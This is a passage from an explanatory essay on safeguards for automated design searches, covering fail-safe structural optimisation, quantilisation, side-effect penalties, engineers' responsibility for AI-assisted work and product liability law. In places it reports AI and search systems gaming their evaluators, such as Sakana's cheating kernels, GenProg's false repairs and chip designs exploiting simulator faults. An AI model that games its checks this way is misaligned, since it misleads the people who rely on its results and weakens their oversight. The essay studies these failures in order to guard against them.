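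Robust optimisation could also apply to buses. If Louisville's planners had required a schedule that worked for any stopping time between AlphaRoute's figures and the district's slower ones, the schedule would have had to allow for the slower ones. By the rough estimate made earlier, this would have taken more buses than the district had drivers. The district would still have been short of drivers, but it might have found out before the first day of school.

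### Structures that survive a broken part

Fail-safe topology optimisation uses the same formula, with damage as the condition. The evaluator deletes one piece of a candidate structure, calculates the compliance, puts the piece back and repeats this for the next piece. The candidate's score is the worst compliance calculated.

An ordinary search reduces the three-bar cantilever to two bars. Fairclough, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive topology optimization of fail-safe truss structures*, calculate that a version strong enough to survive the loss of any one bar needs 2.5 times as much steel. If the amount of steel is fixed, the structure becomes less stiff instead. In a version by Stolpe that they discuss, the intact structure's compliance rises by more than 35 percent.

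Because a solid plate has no bars to delete, fail-safe methods for plates delete patches of material instead. Hederberg and Thore (2021), in *Topology optimization for fail-safe designs using moving morphable components*, credit Jansen and colleagues with the first such method, published in 2014. It deletes a square patch at nearly every possible position in turn, which takes thousands of calculations for each candidate design. In 2016 Zhou and Fleury reduced the number of calculations by laying the patches side by side, like tiles. Both methods have results for the same plate, which is 180 units long and 60 high, fixed along its left edge and loaded at the middle of its right edge. Material may fill 40 percent of the plate.

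| Search | Width of patch | Patches tested | Compliance when intact | Worst compliance when damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen, ordinary | none | 0 | 202 | not given |
| Jansen, fail-safe | 10 | 7,701 | 239 | 352 |
| Jansen, fail-safe | 22 | 5,421 | 304 | 714 |
| Zhou and Fleury, ordinary | none | 0 | 222 | not given |
| Zhou and Fleury, fail-safe | 10 | 108 | 300 | 405 |
| Zhou and Fleury, fail-safe | 22 | 26 | 350 | 644 |

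Protecting the plate against the small patch raised its compliance when intact by 18 percent with Jansen's method and 35 percent with Zhou and Fleury's. Protecting it against the large patch raised it by 50 and 58 percent. Some of the difference between the methods comes from the software, because Zhou and Fleury's designs keep a fringe of half-dense material that makes them seem less stiff.

For the large patch, Zhou and Fleury's worst result (644) comes from only 26 positions, while Jansen's (714) comes from 5,421. Zhou and Fleury's looks better, but a patch that straddles two tiles might do more harm than any of the 26.

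Ambrozkiewicz and Kriegesmann investigated this weakness in *Adaptive strategies for fail-safe topology optimization* (2018) and, according to Hederberg and Thore, found that Zhou and Fleury's method was sensitive to damage zones that the optimisation had not included. *A 140 line MATLAB code for topology optimization problems with probabilistic parameters* (2025) reports an example in which the search minimised average compliance over 60 possible damage cases and reached 380. The same design averaged 491 over all possible cases, which is 29 percent worse. The 60 cases may have been milder than the rest to begin with, so the search may not have caused the whole gap.

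A list of damage cases thus has the same defect as a list of loads. Hederberg and Thore reduce this defect by adding a second search, which moves the damage patch on each candidate structure in whatever direction increases the compliance. This search can stop at a position that is only locally the worst, so they start it from many places and keep the most harmful result. In their examples, this method gave more robust structures than fixed patches did, but it cannot guarantee finding the worst damage. They also complain that earlier studies had done very little to verify that their designs were fail-safe, and their own paper includes damage maps for this purpose.

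### How the definition of damage can cancel the protection

Engineers often define damage to a truss as the loss of any one bar. Fairclough and colleagues show that a search can produce a truss that survives this damage without making it safer against a collision.

Suppose a search replaces one bar with n thin strands lying almost on top of each other. If one strand breaks, the remaining n − 1 must carry the load, so the bundle needs this much extra steel:

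extra steel = 1 / (n − 1)

The extra is 100 percent with two strands, 10 percent with 11, and 1 percent with 101. The more strands the search can use, the closer its design gets to the ordinary one. A lorry that hits the bundle breaks all the strands at once.

When Fairclough and colleagues gave the cantilever more points where bars could meet the wall, the steel it needed fell from 2.5 times the ordinary amount towards the ordinary amount. Their model overstates the benefit because it leaves out buckling, allowing a thin strand in compression the same stress as a thick bar.

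They then changed the definition, so that damage destroyed every bar passing through a circle. The results for a square cantilever with a grid of 81 joints show how much depends on the rule:

| Bars allowed | Damage | Extra steel over the ordinary design |
|---|---|---|
| Between neighbouring joints only | Any one bar | 66 percent |
| Between any two joints | Any one bar | 17 percent |
| Between neighbouring joints only | Everything in a circle | 85 percent |
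| Between any two joints | Everything in a circle | 79 percent |

The last row suggests that most of the apparent saving on safety came from bundles, although the first two rows alone could make it look like the result of more freedom.

The circle's radius in the table is about a third of the distance between joints. Making it very slightly larger raised the steel needed by 28 percent, because the damage could then remove one more important bar near the load. Someone has to choose the radius with a real danger in mind, such as a vehicle or an explosion. A bundle may be a good answer to other dangers, such as cracks, because separate strands can stop a crack from spreading.

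A similar problem may arise with joints. In *Simultaneous topology and fastener layout optimization of assemblies considering joint failure*, Ambrozkiewicz and Kriegesmann (2020) let a search move the joints that hold an assembly together, allowing for the failure of a joint. Unless such a search must keep joints a minimum distance apart, it could put two of them in almost the same place. The calculation would treat each as a full backup for the other, but one accident could break both.

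Long computing times used to be a major drawback of designing fail-safe trusses. Fairclough and colleagues start the search with few possible bars and no damage cases, then add only the bars that would save steel and the damage cases that the current design fails. They prove that this gives the same final amount of steel as considering every possible bar and damage case from the start. The method cut the time for one truss from about 30 minutes to 43 seconds, and made it possible to solve problems with more than 16,000 bars and as many damage cases. The model leaves out how the structure swings after a sudden break, so the results still need a fuller analysis.

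### Neural networks that imitate the fail-safe search

A neural network trained on fail-safe designs can avoid most of the damage calculations. Hamann and Kriegesmann (2026), in *Fail-safe topology optimization using artificial neural networks*, generated 12,417 pairs of designs, each with an ordinary and a fail-safe solution to the same problem. They trained a network to turn the ordinary design into the fail-safe one. The network's output can contain members that connect to nothing, so a short conventional search then repairs it.

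The whole process took 46 minutes on average, compared with more than five hours for the full fail-safe search. In the median test case, the worst compliance after damage for the network's design was 96 percent lower than for the ordinary design, but 85 percent higher than for the full search's design. In about one test case in 28, the network's design did worse than the ordinary one.

The network did worse still on unfamiliar problems. Hamann and Kriegesmann gave it a plate with a new shape, new supports and four loads of different sizes. The network's design still had spare load paths, but under patch damage it performed far worse than the full search's design. It did even worse when they also changed the size of the damage, as expected, because the network has no input for damage size. These were single examples, so they show that the weakness exists but not how often it matters.

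Generating the training data also took so much computing that a user would have to design 15,563 structures before the method saved any time overall. Hamann and Kriegesmann call this number unrealistic and warn against using the method in safety-critical work without careful validation.

Their most useful result may be about the older method. They tested all the designs again, deleting whole load paths instead of square patches. By this measure, 5 percent of the full search's designs were worse than ordinary designs with no protection. In some, the damage was closer to the load than the search had allowed for. In others, a member ran between two neighbouring patches, so neither patch had ever removed it completely.

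### Do more objectives stop a search from gaming?

If designers know which variable they have left out, they can add it to the score or make it a constraint. Radiotherapy planners do this when they outline tissue they had forgotten, and some of the face recognition networks benefited from a second objective. But in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimising an objective that includes more attributes still pushes every attribute it omits to its lowest value.

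Sankaralingam accepts that an automated search for chip designs can game a badly chosen objective, and proposes three defences. The system would score speed, delay, power use and cost together, since "gaming one metric typically degrades others". It would test designs on a wide range of real workloads. Data from chips in use would reveal any gap between the score and the real value to customers.

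The first defence works against a trick that improves one number by worsening another, such as a chip that gains speed by using more power, but not against a trick that improves all four. If a fault in the simulator lets a chip skip part of a calculation without failing, the chip completes more work per second, finishes each task sooner, uses less power and may need less silicon. Sakana's cheating kernels were fast for a similar reason. Four scores from one simulator share its faults, so they give much less protection than four independent checks. A chip could also let one customer's program read another's data without worsening any of the four scores.

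Varied workloads make it harder for a design to fit one narrow benchmark, but they would not expose a simulator fault that affects every workload.

Data from real use is the best of the three defences, because measurements from a working chip don't contain the simulator's errors. But the data arrives only after customers have the chip, and Sankaralingam acknowledges that none exists for a first generation. Finding a mistake this late may only cost money with chips, but a roof could collapse before anyone finds the mistake in its design. The proposed data also consists of measurements such as power, stalls and delays, so a harm that changes none of these would remain an omitted variable.

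Sankaralingam's experiments do not test the claim. The main one checked only whether language models' ideas were workable, and others produced summaries of papers and new simulation code. Researchers could test the claim directly by planting a loophole in a simulator and counting how often a search exploits it with one objective and with four. In addition to the three defences, Sankaralingam keeps people in charge of major decisions, such as whether to manufacture a chip.

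### Tests kept out of the search

A held-out test is one that the search does not use to choose its winner. It counters the optimiser's curse because the search did not choose the winner for a lucky score on that test.

In the earlier example, all 1,000 brackets have a true stress of 100 megapascals, above the safe limit of 90. The search's program has a typical error of 5 percent and predicts about 84 for the winner, so it wrongly passes that bracket. The engineer can check the winner with one extra analysis, using a second program that is no more accurate but makes independent errors. On average, the second program will predict 100, and it has only a 2.3 percent chance of wrongly passing the bracket.

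If the bracket fails, she may be tempted to send the next one for checking, and then the one after that. The chance that at least one unsafe bracket passes after k checks is:

1 − (1 − 0.023)ᵏ

| Brackets checked | Chance that an unsafe one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 percent |
| 10 | 21 percent |
| 30 | 50 percent |
| 100 | 90 percent |

By continuing until a design passes the second program, she has made that program part of the search and is again selecting for lucky errors, even though the program is as accurate as before. The test becomes less useful even faster if she feeds the reason for each failure back into the search, because the search can then target the remaining gaps. GenProg received no such feedback, yet it still found new false repairs after Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed the old ones.

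She can keep the test reliable for longer by counting her attempts and making it stricter. To keep the overall risk at 2.3 percent over 30 brackets, she would have to reject any with a predicted stress above about 84 instead of 90. The stricter limit would also reject some safe brackets, so she would use more steel. She can also save one last test, perhaps a physical one, for the bracket she means to build. If that bracket fails, she needs a new test for its replacement.

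The second evaluator also has to make different mistakes from the first. If both programs ignore buckling, neither will detect that a bracket is going to buckle. Hamann and Kriegesmann's second test defined damage differently, so it found faults that the patches had missed.

### Searching less hard

Another approach is to assume that the evaluator has faults and make the search less likely to find them. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation. A quantiliser starts with a pool of designs that people consider reasonably safe, such as those a company's engineers would normally produce. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, rather than taking the best-scoring design.

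Suppose the pool has 1,000 brackets. One is useless but gets the best score because it triggers a fault in the evaluator. The other 999 are sound, and their weights are spread evenly between 2 and 3 kilograms.

| Rule | Chance of picking the useless bracket | Average weight of a sound pick |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best score | 100 percent | none picked |
| Random pick from the top 1 percent | 10 percent | 2.00 kg |
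| Random pick from the top 10 percent | 1 percent | 2.05 kg |
| Random pick from the top half | 0.2 percent | 2.25 kg |
| Random pick from the whole pool | 0.1 percent | 2.50 kg |

Choosing from the top 10 percent adds about 50 grams compared with the lightest sound bracket and cuts the risk from certainty to 1 in 100. In general, a quantiliser that chooses from the top fraction q of the pool picks any given design at most 1/q times as often as a random draw from the whole pool, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the pool's average. When q is 10 percent, the limit is ten times the average.

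The guarantee is only useful if harmful designs are rare in the pool. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 brackets are the lightest because they lack the diagonal that resists a sideways push. They then make up half of the top 10 percent, so the quantiliser picks one of them half the time. Quantilisation therefore helps with rare faults in the evaluator but much less with an ordinary omission that makes designs score better. It also gives up any design that is both unusual and excellent, which is often what an engineer wants from a search.

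A conservative evaluator lowers the scores of unfamiliar designs, but the search can still pick the design with the highest score. Trabucco and colleagues trained their network to score designs this way. A cruder version subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance from known designs, and its effect is easy to calculate.

Recall the part whose true quality is 10t − t², where every known example has a dimension t between 0 and 2. The learned evaluator predicts 8t + 0.67, which leads an ordinary search to the worthless part at t = 10. Now subtract k(t − 2)² from the prediction for any t above 2. The search will pick t = 2 + 4/k, up to the maximum of 10:

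| Strength of penalty, k | Chosen t | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 3 | 21 |
| 40 | 2.1 | 16.6 |

The best known part has a quality of 16, and the best possible part has 25. A moderate penalty achieves most of that improvement, a very strong one hardly improves on what the company already makes, and a weak one gives no protection. The engineer cannot work out the right value of k from the old data, because they contain no parts with t above 2. She has to build and test a few parts slightly outside the known range.

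### Penalties for side effects

The safeguards described so far require someone to specify the missing variable, a range of conditions or a pool of safe designs. Side-effect penalties are meant to protect things that nobody has specified. They come from research on machines that act step by step, such as robots.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues developed, gives the machine a set of extra goals besides its task. It does not have to pursue them. Before each action, it estimates how well it could achieve each extra goal after acting and after doing nothing, and the difference counts against the action:

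score = task reward − λ × average change in ability to reach the extra goals

Suppose a warehouse robot can take a short route that knocks over a shelf or a longer one that does not. The short route earns 10 points for the task but changes the robot's abilities by an average of 6. The long route earns 9 and changes them by 1. Each route's score is its points minus λ times the change. If λ is 0.5, the short route scores 7 and the long one 8.5, so the robot takes the long route. If λ is 0.1, the scores are 9.4 and 8.9, so it takes the short route and knocks over the shelf. If λ is 20, both scores are negative, and the robot does better to stay where it is. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages the robot from acquiring power it does not need.

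In small grid worlds, machines with this penalty avoided irreversible side effects, such as pushing a crate into a corner from which it could not be moved. The penalty worked even when the extra goals were random and unrelated to what the designers cared about. Turner and colleagues later tried it in larger, randomly generated worlds based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With a single random extra goal, the machine completed its task and avoided many side effects, though its performance dropped modestly.

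The future-task method, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, rewards the machine for keeping possible later tasks achievable. Breaking a vase lowers this reward because tasks that need the vase become impossible. But the reward can make a machine interfere with people. A robot beside a conveyor belt might take a plate of sushi to stop a diner from eating it, because eating it would also rule out later tasks. The method therefore ignores tasks that would have become impossible even if the machine had done nothing. In grid worlds, the method prevented this interference and avoided side effects better than a simple penalty for irreversible actions.

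A version for design searches could take points off a bus plan if it made likely later requests hard to meet, such as adding stops or carrying newly enrolled children. Louisville's plan might have scored badly, because staff had to add 5,000 stops to a schedule with hardly any slack. But someone would have to choose the later requests, and the method would then be close to ordinary robust optimisation.

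A more basic problem is that both methods measure what remains achievable, and a person can suffer without any change in that. Nausea from a badly placed beam may pass within weeks and leave every later task as achievable as before. Random extra goals are likely to involve most of the objects in a small grid world, but in a hospital they could miss the patient's comfort entirely. A machine would also need a learned model to estimate what it can do in such a complicated place, which brings back the errors of learned evaluators.

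In 2025, Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, built a form of attainable utility preservation into a mathematical framework for machines that accept correction and shutdown. His work consists of proofs, not trials in a factory or hospital. The 2026 work on automated design by Sankaralingam and by Hamann and Kriegesmann uses neither penalty. Experimental support for both penalties therefore still comes mainly from simple simulated worlds, so they are the least tested of these safeguards for practical design.

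### Matching safeguards to failures

The costs in this table come from calculations and simulations, since none of these studies measured injuries.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust optimisation | Loads or delays that differ from the plan | 0.2 to 56 percent more compliance under the listed loads | Conditions outside the stated set |
| Fail-safe optimisation | Collapse after one part breaks | 18 to 58 percent more compliance in the intact plate; 17 to 150 percent more steel in the trusses | Damage of another size, shape or position |
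| Neural-network fail-safe design | The same, with less computing per design | 85 percent more compliance after damage than the full search | Unfamiliar problems |
| Added objectives and constraints | Omitted variables that someone has identified | Depends on the variable | Variables nobody has identified; faults that all the scores share |
| Held-out tests | The optimiser's curse and specification gaming | One more analysis or physical test per check | Wear from repeated use; faults shared with the search's evaluator |
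| Quantilisation | Rare faults in the evaluator | About 50 grams per bracket in the invented example | Harmful designs that are common in the pool |
| Conservative evaluators | Overestimates for unfamiliar designs | Missed improvements | How strong to make the penalty |
| Side-effect penalties | Lasting changes that nobody thought to forbid | Modest in simulated worlds, unknown elsewhere | Harm that leaves later tasks achievable |

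## Who must check an automated design, and who answers for the harm?

Somebody has to decide which loads, delays and side effects a search must account for, and somebody else should check that decision before people depend on the result. Structural engineering has long-established rules for both jobs, and hospitals have measured how much their checks catch. A school district that buys a bus plan has to write most of its own rules.

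### The engineer who signs

In the United States, drawings for a building or bridge usually need the seal of a licensed engineer, who takes personal responsibility for them and can lose the licence over bad work. The engineer must have had "responsible charge" of the design, which the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines as active engagement from conception to completion. Reviewing drawings that someone else has finished does not count.

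*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an NSPE ethics opinion announced in September 2025 (NSPE's *PE Matters*, 2025), applies this rule to an automated design. In the case it considers, an environmental engineer has lost the mentor who used to review his work. He uses one AI tool to draft a report and another, which he has never used before, to draw up changes to a groundwater system. He checks the report thoroughly but gives the drawings only a cursory review. His client then finds that the drawings have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

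NSPE's ethics board held that the engineer acted unethically by sealing the drawings without having had responsible charge of them. It did not object to the drawing tool itself. The board compared the tool to an intern, for whom engineers set guidelines and constraints and whose answers they challenge until they understand them.

By that standard, the engineer with the television bracket is in charge of her design if she chose the loads and limits and questioned the result. She is probably not in charge if a supplier sends her a finished bracket and she only checks the stresses.

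The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, which licenses the state's engineers, holds them fully responsible for their work, however much AI contributed to it. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) also tell them to keep records of the tool's input and output data. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) likewise leaves responsibility for the final decision with the engineer.

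Professional bodies disagree about whether engineers should tell clients that they used AI. NSPE's board found no general duty to disclose the use of AI, but recommends considering disclosure when the tool has played a large part. In *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers tells engineers always to be open with clients about their use of AI.

Licensing covers only some automated designs. Most American states exempt engineers who design products for the manufacturer that employs them, so a seat bracket for a car normally needs no engineer's seal. A bus schedule doesn't normally need one either. NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) proposes that people who develop or oversee AI with a direct effect on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers.

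### Checking a design that nobody can explain

A checker can find out whether a bracket will hold a television by analysing the finished design herself, even if she doesn't know why it has that shape. This takes far less work than the search did. Steel bends the same way whether a person or a program designed the bracket, though a strange shape may need a more careful model.

Explanations matter more for finding omissions. A human designer can say that a diagonal member is there in case somebody grabs the bracket, and a colleague can then ask what would happen if two people did. No such reason exists for the members of a design produced by an automated search, because the search kept whichever ones improved the score under the listed conditions.

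But the engineer can still state those conditions. North Carolina requires an engineer in responsible charge to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, according to the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026). If a checker asks why the bracket has no diagonal, the engineer can answer fully by saying that none of the loads she listed needed one, and the checker can then see what is wrong. Saying that the software left it out would not answer the question. So the checker should receive the objective, the constraints, the list of loads and the limits of the evaluator along with the drawing, and then try conditions that are not on the list.

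This is harder when a language model proposes the designs. The model can give a fluent reason for every part of a design, but the search kept the design because of its score, and the reason may be unrelated to that score.

Checkers may also trust software too much. Göpfert and colleagues expect human oversight to decline as automated design systems make fewer errors, which would make the remaining errors harder to catch. They also cite studies in which programmers who used AI tools were overconfident about the security of their code. The prediction about oversight is reasonable, but it is not based on measurements of engineers' behaviour.

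In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers gave the correct grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and only about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from about 82 percent to about 45 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

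The Institution of Structural Engineers recommends that a senior engineer review any design an AI tool produces. If engineers trust software as these radiologists did, the reviewer should make her own estimate before seeing the tool's answer. The institution also warns that if AI does junior engineers' work, they may not gain the skills to review such work later. It advises firms to withhold such tools from their most junior staff until those staff can show that they understand the process themselves.

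### Two chances to catch a mistake

Britain has required independent approval of nearly all road structures since the 1970s, after several bridges around the world failed (Designing Buildings, *Design and Check Certificates*). The procedure suits automated search well, although it was not written for it. National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025, superseded by April 2026) divides the process into two stages.

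Before starting the detailed design, the designer writes down the criteria it must meet in a document called the approval in principle. A technical approval authority reviews and signs these criteria but does not review calculations. If the design later departs from the agreed criteria, the approval is invalid until the authority agrees to a revision.

Then a checker examines the detailed design. Another engineer from the same team can check the simplest structures, but a team from a separate organisation must check those in the most demanding category. The checkers must build their own analytical models, and they may compare results with the designers but not exchange calculation sheets.

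The detailed check guards against errors in the evaluator. A team with its own model of the Hartford roof might have included the bracing that the original model left out. But the check is poor at catching omissions from the design criteria, because both teams work to the same ones. If the criteria list only downward loads, both teams will conclude that the structure is safe, even if their analyses are excellent. Omissions have to be found in the first stage, when the designer must address accidents and misuse as well as ordinary loads. The checker also signs the criteria and must report any that need to change.

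The designer remains responsible after both stages. Under the standard, the authority's agreement does not relieve the designer or the checker of any duty, including ensuring that their computer programs are valid for the job.

Language models could make the second stage less independent. The Institution of Structural Engineers' companion guide on such models, *Calculation models*, says that the checker of a structure in the higher categories should not use the designer's model or any tool built on it. Many firms' in-house tools are wrappers around a few commercial models, so two products with different names can have "common blind spots".

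Suppose the designer's tool and the checker's tool each miss 10 of every 100 faults. If their misses are independent, about one fault in 100 will get past both tools, but if half of each tool's misses are faults that neither can detect, about five will.

The same guide says language models cannot currently serve as independent checkers and do not calculate reliably. Its evidence for the second point is an answer GPT-4 gave in June 2025, and models have become far better at calculation since then. The argument against using one model twice still holds, because even a very good model can make the same mistake both times.

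A newer guide from the Institution of Structural Engineers, *Calculation models* (Lockhart, 2026), covers hand calculations, simulation and automated design, and is intended to help engineers avoid "hidden dangers in automated workflows and default software settings". In the accompanying *Calculation model design and check certificate*, the checker confirms that the data are accurate and the methods suitable. For an automated search, the data would have to include the list of loads.

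### What radiotherapy checks catch

Before radiotherapy, a doctor approves the treatment plan, a medical physicist reviews it, and the staff who run the machine confirm the settings and the patient's position. For intensity-modulated treatment, hospitals often also deliver the planned radiation to a measuring device first, or recalculate the dose with separate software.

Ford and colleagues (2012), in *Quality control quantification*, estimated how much such checks could catch. They took 292 potentially serious incidents, none of which had harmed a patient, from the 4,407 that staff at two American clinics had reported. For each incident, they asked which of 15 common checks could have detected it. The physicist's review could have caught 63 percent, and no other check could have caught half. Seven checks together could have caught 97 percent, and measuring the dose before treatment added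 little.

These figures measure what a check could catch if the reviewer noticed everything. Gopan and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors in radiation therapy*, found that physicists at one hospital caught 47 (38 percent) of the 125 potentially serious errors that their review could have detected.

Both studies used errors that somebody eventually reported, so neither could count those that everyone missed. Most of the errors they covered were mistakes such as a wrong position or a plan that did not match the prescription. A plan that sends 30 gray through an unlisted part of the brain contains no such mistake. The machine delivers exactly the planned dose, and the measuring device confirms it. Clinicians had reviewed the plan for the woman with ulcerated lips, and it met every limit they had set.

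To find omissions, a reviewer has to check the dose outside the outlined organs. Software could help by listing the places outside the target where the dose is highest, whether or not they are in an outlined organ. A doctor would still have to judge whether the dose there matters.

### Boston's school times

Families cannot check a bus plan that they have not seen. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose work led to AlphaRoute, helped Boston's school district search for new start times. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the method, which let the district compare sets of times that balanced transport costs against other aims, such as later starts for teenagers.

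In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a reform of school start times, and the district published a new start time for each school. By the district's figures, the plan would have raised the share of older students starting at 8 a.m. or later from 27 to 94 percent, and cut the share of elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. from 33 to 15 percent. But most schools would have had to change their times, and some young children would have started at 7:15. Parents objected loudly, and the district withdrew the plan about two weeks after publishing it, before it took effect.

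Louisville's school district also consulted families, but about school choice rather than the bus routes. Prismatic Services reports that the district held listening sessions with maps of the school options. The bus routes were not ready until weeks before school began, so most families could not judge them until they used them.

Public review would have caught only part of what went wrong there. Parents can see that a stop is across a dangerous road, or that a six-year-old who starts school at 7:15 will finish hours before the working day ends, but not that the plan allows 30 seconds for a stop that takes 60.

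A serious objection to giving parents this power is that the people who come to meetings may be those whom the present system serves best. Bertsimas and colleagues argue that school times set without such a method can be inequitable. Joi Ito had co-written an article criticising Boston's plan, but he took the researchers' side in a 2018 Wired article, *What the Boston School Bus Schedule Can Teach Us About AI*. He wrote that the old times favoured white and better-off families, and that the new ones would have shared the convenient times more evenly.

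If the researchers are right, the protest kept an unfair arrangement in place and left many teenagers with early starts that doctors advise against. But the researchers have an interest in defending their plan, and even if it is fairer on average, a parent on a fixed shift would still have to pay for childcare every afternoon. Poorer families may find such a change hardest to manage.

A district could test the objection by publishing who gains and who loses, by income and neighbourhood, under both the old times and the new. It could also ask a random sample of families instead of relying on those who come to meetings, so that the families who would benefit count too.

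### What a buyer should require

The Louisville audit suggests what a public body should settle before it buys an optimised plan.

The buyer and the supplier need to agree on the objective and every important setting in writing. Louisville asked for a better student experience, but its supplier's notes put the bus count first. Under a rule like the one for British bridges, cutting the time at each stop from 60 seconds to 30 would have invalidated the approval until the district agreed to the change. Written records would also help whoever has to correct the plan later. Prismatic Services found that few district staff had kept notes of meetings or of the reasons for decisions, so the auditors had to rely partly on people's memories.

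The people who will run the plan should help set its terms. A state audit in November 2020 recommended including the transport department in discussions of school choice. A presentation to the school board a month later covered the audit but gave no details of this recommendation. Staff may also need a safe way to object. Prismatic Services reports that an unusually high number of its interviewees worried about confidentiality, and that a few feared retaliation.

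Drivers should try the routes before children depend on them. If one route in five is badly late, a trial of 20 randomly chosen routes has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. If one route in 50 has a dangerous stop, the same trial has only a 33 percent chance of including one. So a trial this size can reveal a general error in the timings, but the district still has to inspect every stop. Each driver should also complete a full chain of runs, with realistic pauses for boarding, because delays build up from one run to the next.

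Introducing the plan in stages limits the harm from problems the trial misses. Louisville's abandoned 2022 test would have moved a "small number of schools" to a 9:55 start. The schools in such a stage have to share buses only with one another, or their delays will spread to schools that have not changed.

Finally, the buyer needs a fallback plan in case the new design fails. Louisville could not simply have returned to its old plan, because it had too few drivers for the old routes. The district would have had to decide in advance which services to cut, but it did not make that decision until the following spring.

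### Liability in the European Union

When a check fails and somebody gets hurt, liability law determines who pays. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarises the European Union's revised rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive.

Under both directives, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts take foreseeable use into account. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that its software worked as specified. A bracket that folds when somebody grabs it may be defective even though it met every condition in the search.

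The biggest change is that software now clearly counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that software developers, including developers of AI systems, count as manufacturers. The directive also covers digital manufacturing files, such as those that drive 3D printers. But the recital in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* excludes information and mere source code. It could therefore matter whether a design firm supplies a printer file, which is a product, or a report recommending the same shape, which is probably information.

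The new rules also widen what people can claim for. Inside Privacy lists psychological harm and property damage of any amount, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, adds lost data. The rules do not cover money that an AI agent loses for its user, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Most of the harm to Louisville's families, such as lost school days and hours of worry, would probably not qualify either.

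Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) highlights new duties to disclose evidence, which should make claims easier to prove. If a defendant withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. For an optimised part, useful evidence would include the list of loads, the settings and the designs that the search rejected.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in the summer of 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on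 4 December. An injured person generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline they may have to sue under the old law.

The Commission also withdrew the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules discuss the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parliament was split on the question in October.

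### Where the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, so it does not cover a steel bracket just because AI designed it. The Act's strict duties cover AI that acts as a safety component, meaning that it performs a safety function or that its failure would endanger people or property. In products, these duties apply where EU law already requires an outside body to assess the product. They could cover an AI system that controls a machine's emergency stop, but generally not software used only to design the machine's frame.

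The Act is more likely to apply to radiotherapy planning software, because the software is a medical device. If it counts as AI and needs an outside assessment, its maker will have to manage risks, keep technical records, test for accuracy and design the software so that people can oversee it. The Act mentions the danger that overseers will rely too much on an AI system's output.

Some searches may not legally count as AI. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude certain systems for improving mathematical optimisation, including some long-established uses of machine learning to approximate a slow calculation. An error in such an approximation can still lead a search to a dangerous design.

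The Act's duties for safety components in regulated products were originally due to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, they do not yet apply in December 2026.

### The American position

The United States has no general federal law on product liability, so the rules vary by state. In many states, a person who blames a product's design has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. An automated search may make this easier, because it leaves a record of alternatives. General Motors' software, for example, returned about 150 versions of one seat bracket. If a company sold the lightest of 150 designs and it failed and injured someone, that person's lawyer could look for a safer design among the other 149.

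US law is less settled than European law on whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book about mushrooms were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed. Neither case involved engineering software.

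### Who pays for a failed bracket?

Suppose a manufacturer uses another company's search software to design the television bracket, and sells the bracket to a clinic in January 2027. A visitor grabs the bracket, it folds, and the television injures him. There are four possible defendants.

The manufacturer is the easiest party to hold liable. In the EU it is liable without fault if the bracket was defective, and it is foreseeable that people in a waiting room will steady themselves on a bracket. One sideways push in a workshop would have revealed the defect, so even where national law allows the defence, it would be hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. In the United States the manufacturer would face a claim for defective design, and a bracket with a diagonal would be an obvious alternative.

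The software maker has better defences. Its program is a product under the new directive, but the visitor would have to show that the program was defective and that the defect caused his injury. That would be hard if the program worked as its manual described and the manufacturer's engineer left out the sideways load. His case would be stronger if the maker had advertised that the program's brackets were safe to install without further checks. Courts have yet to decide how the new directive applies to a tool that designed a product but is not part of it.

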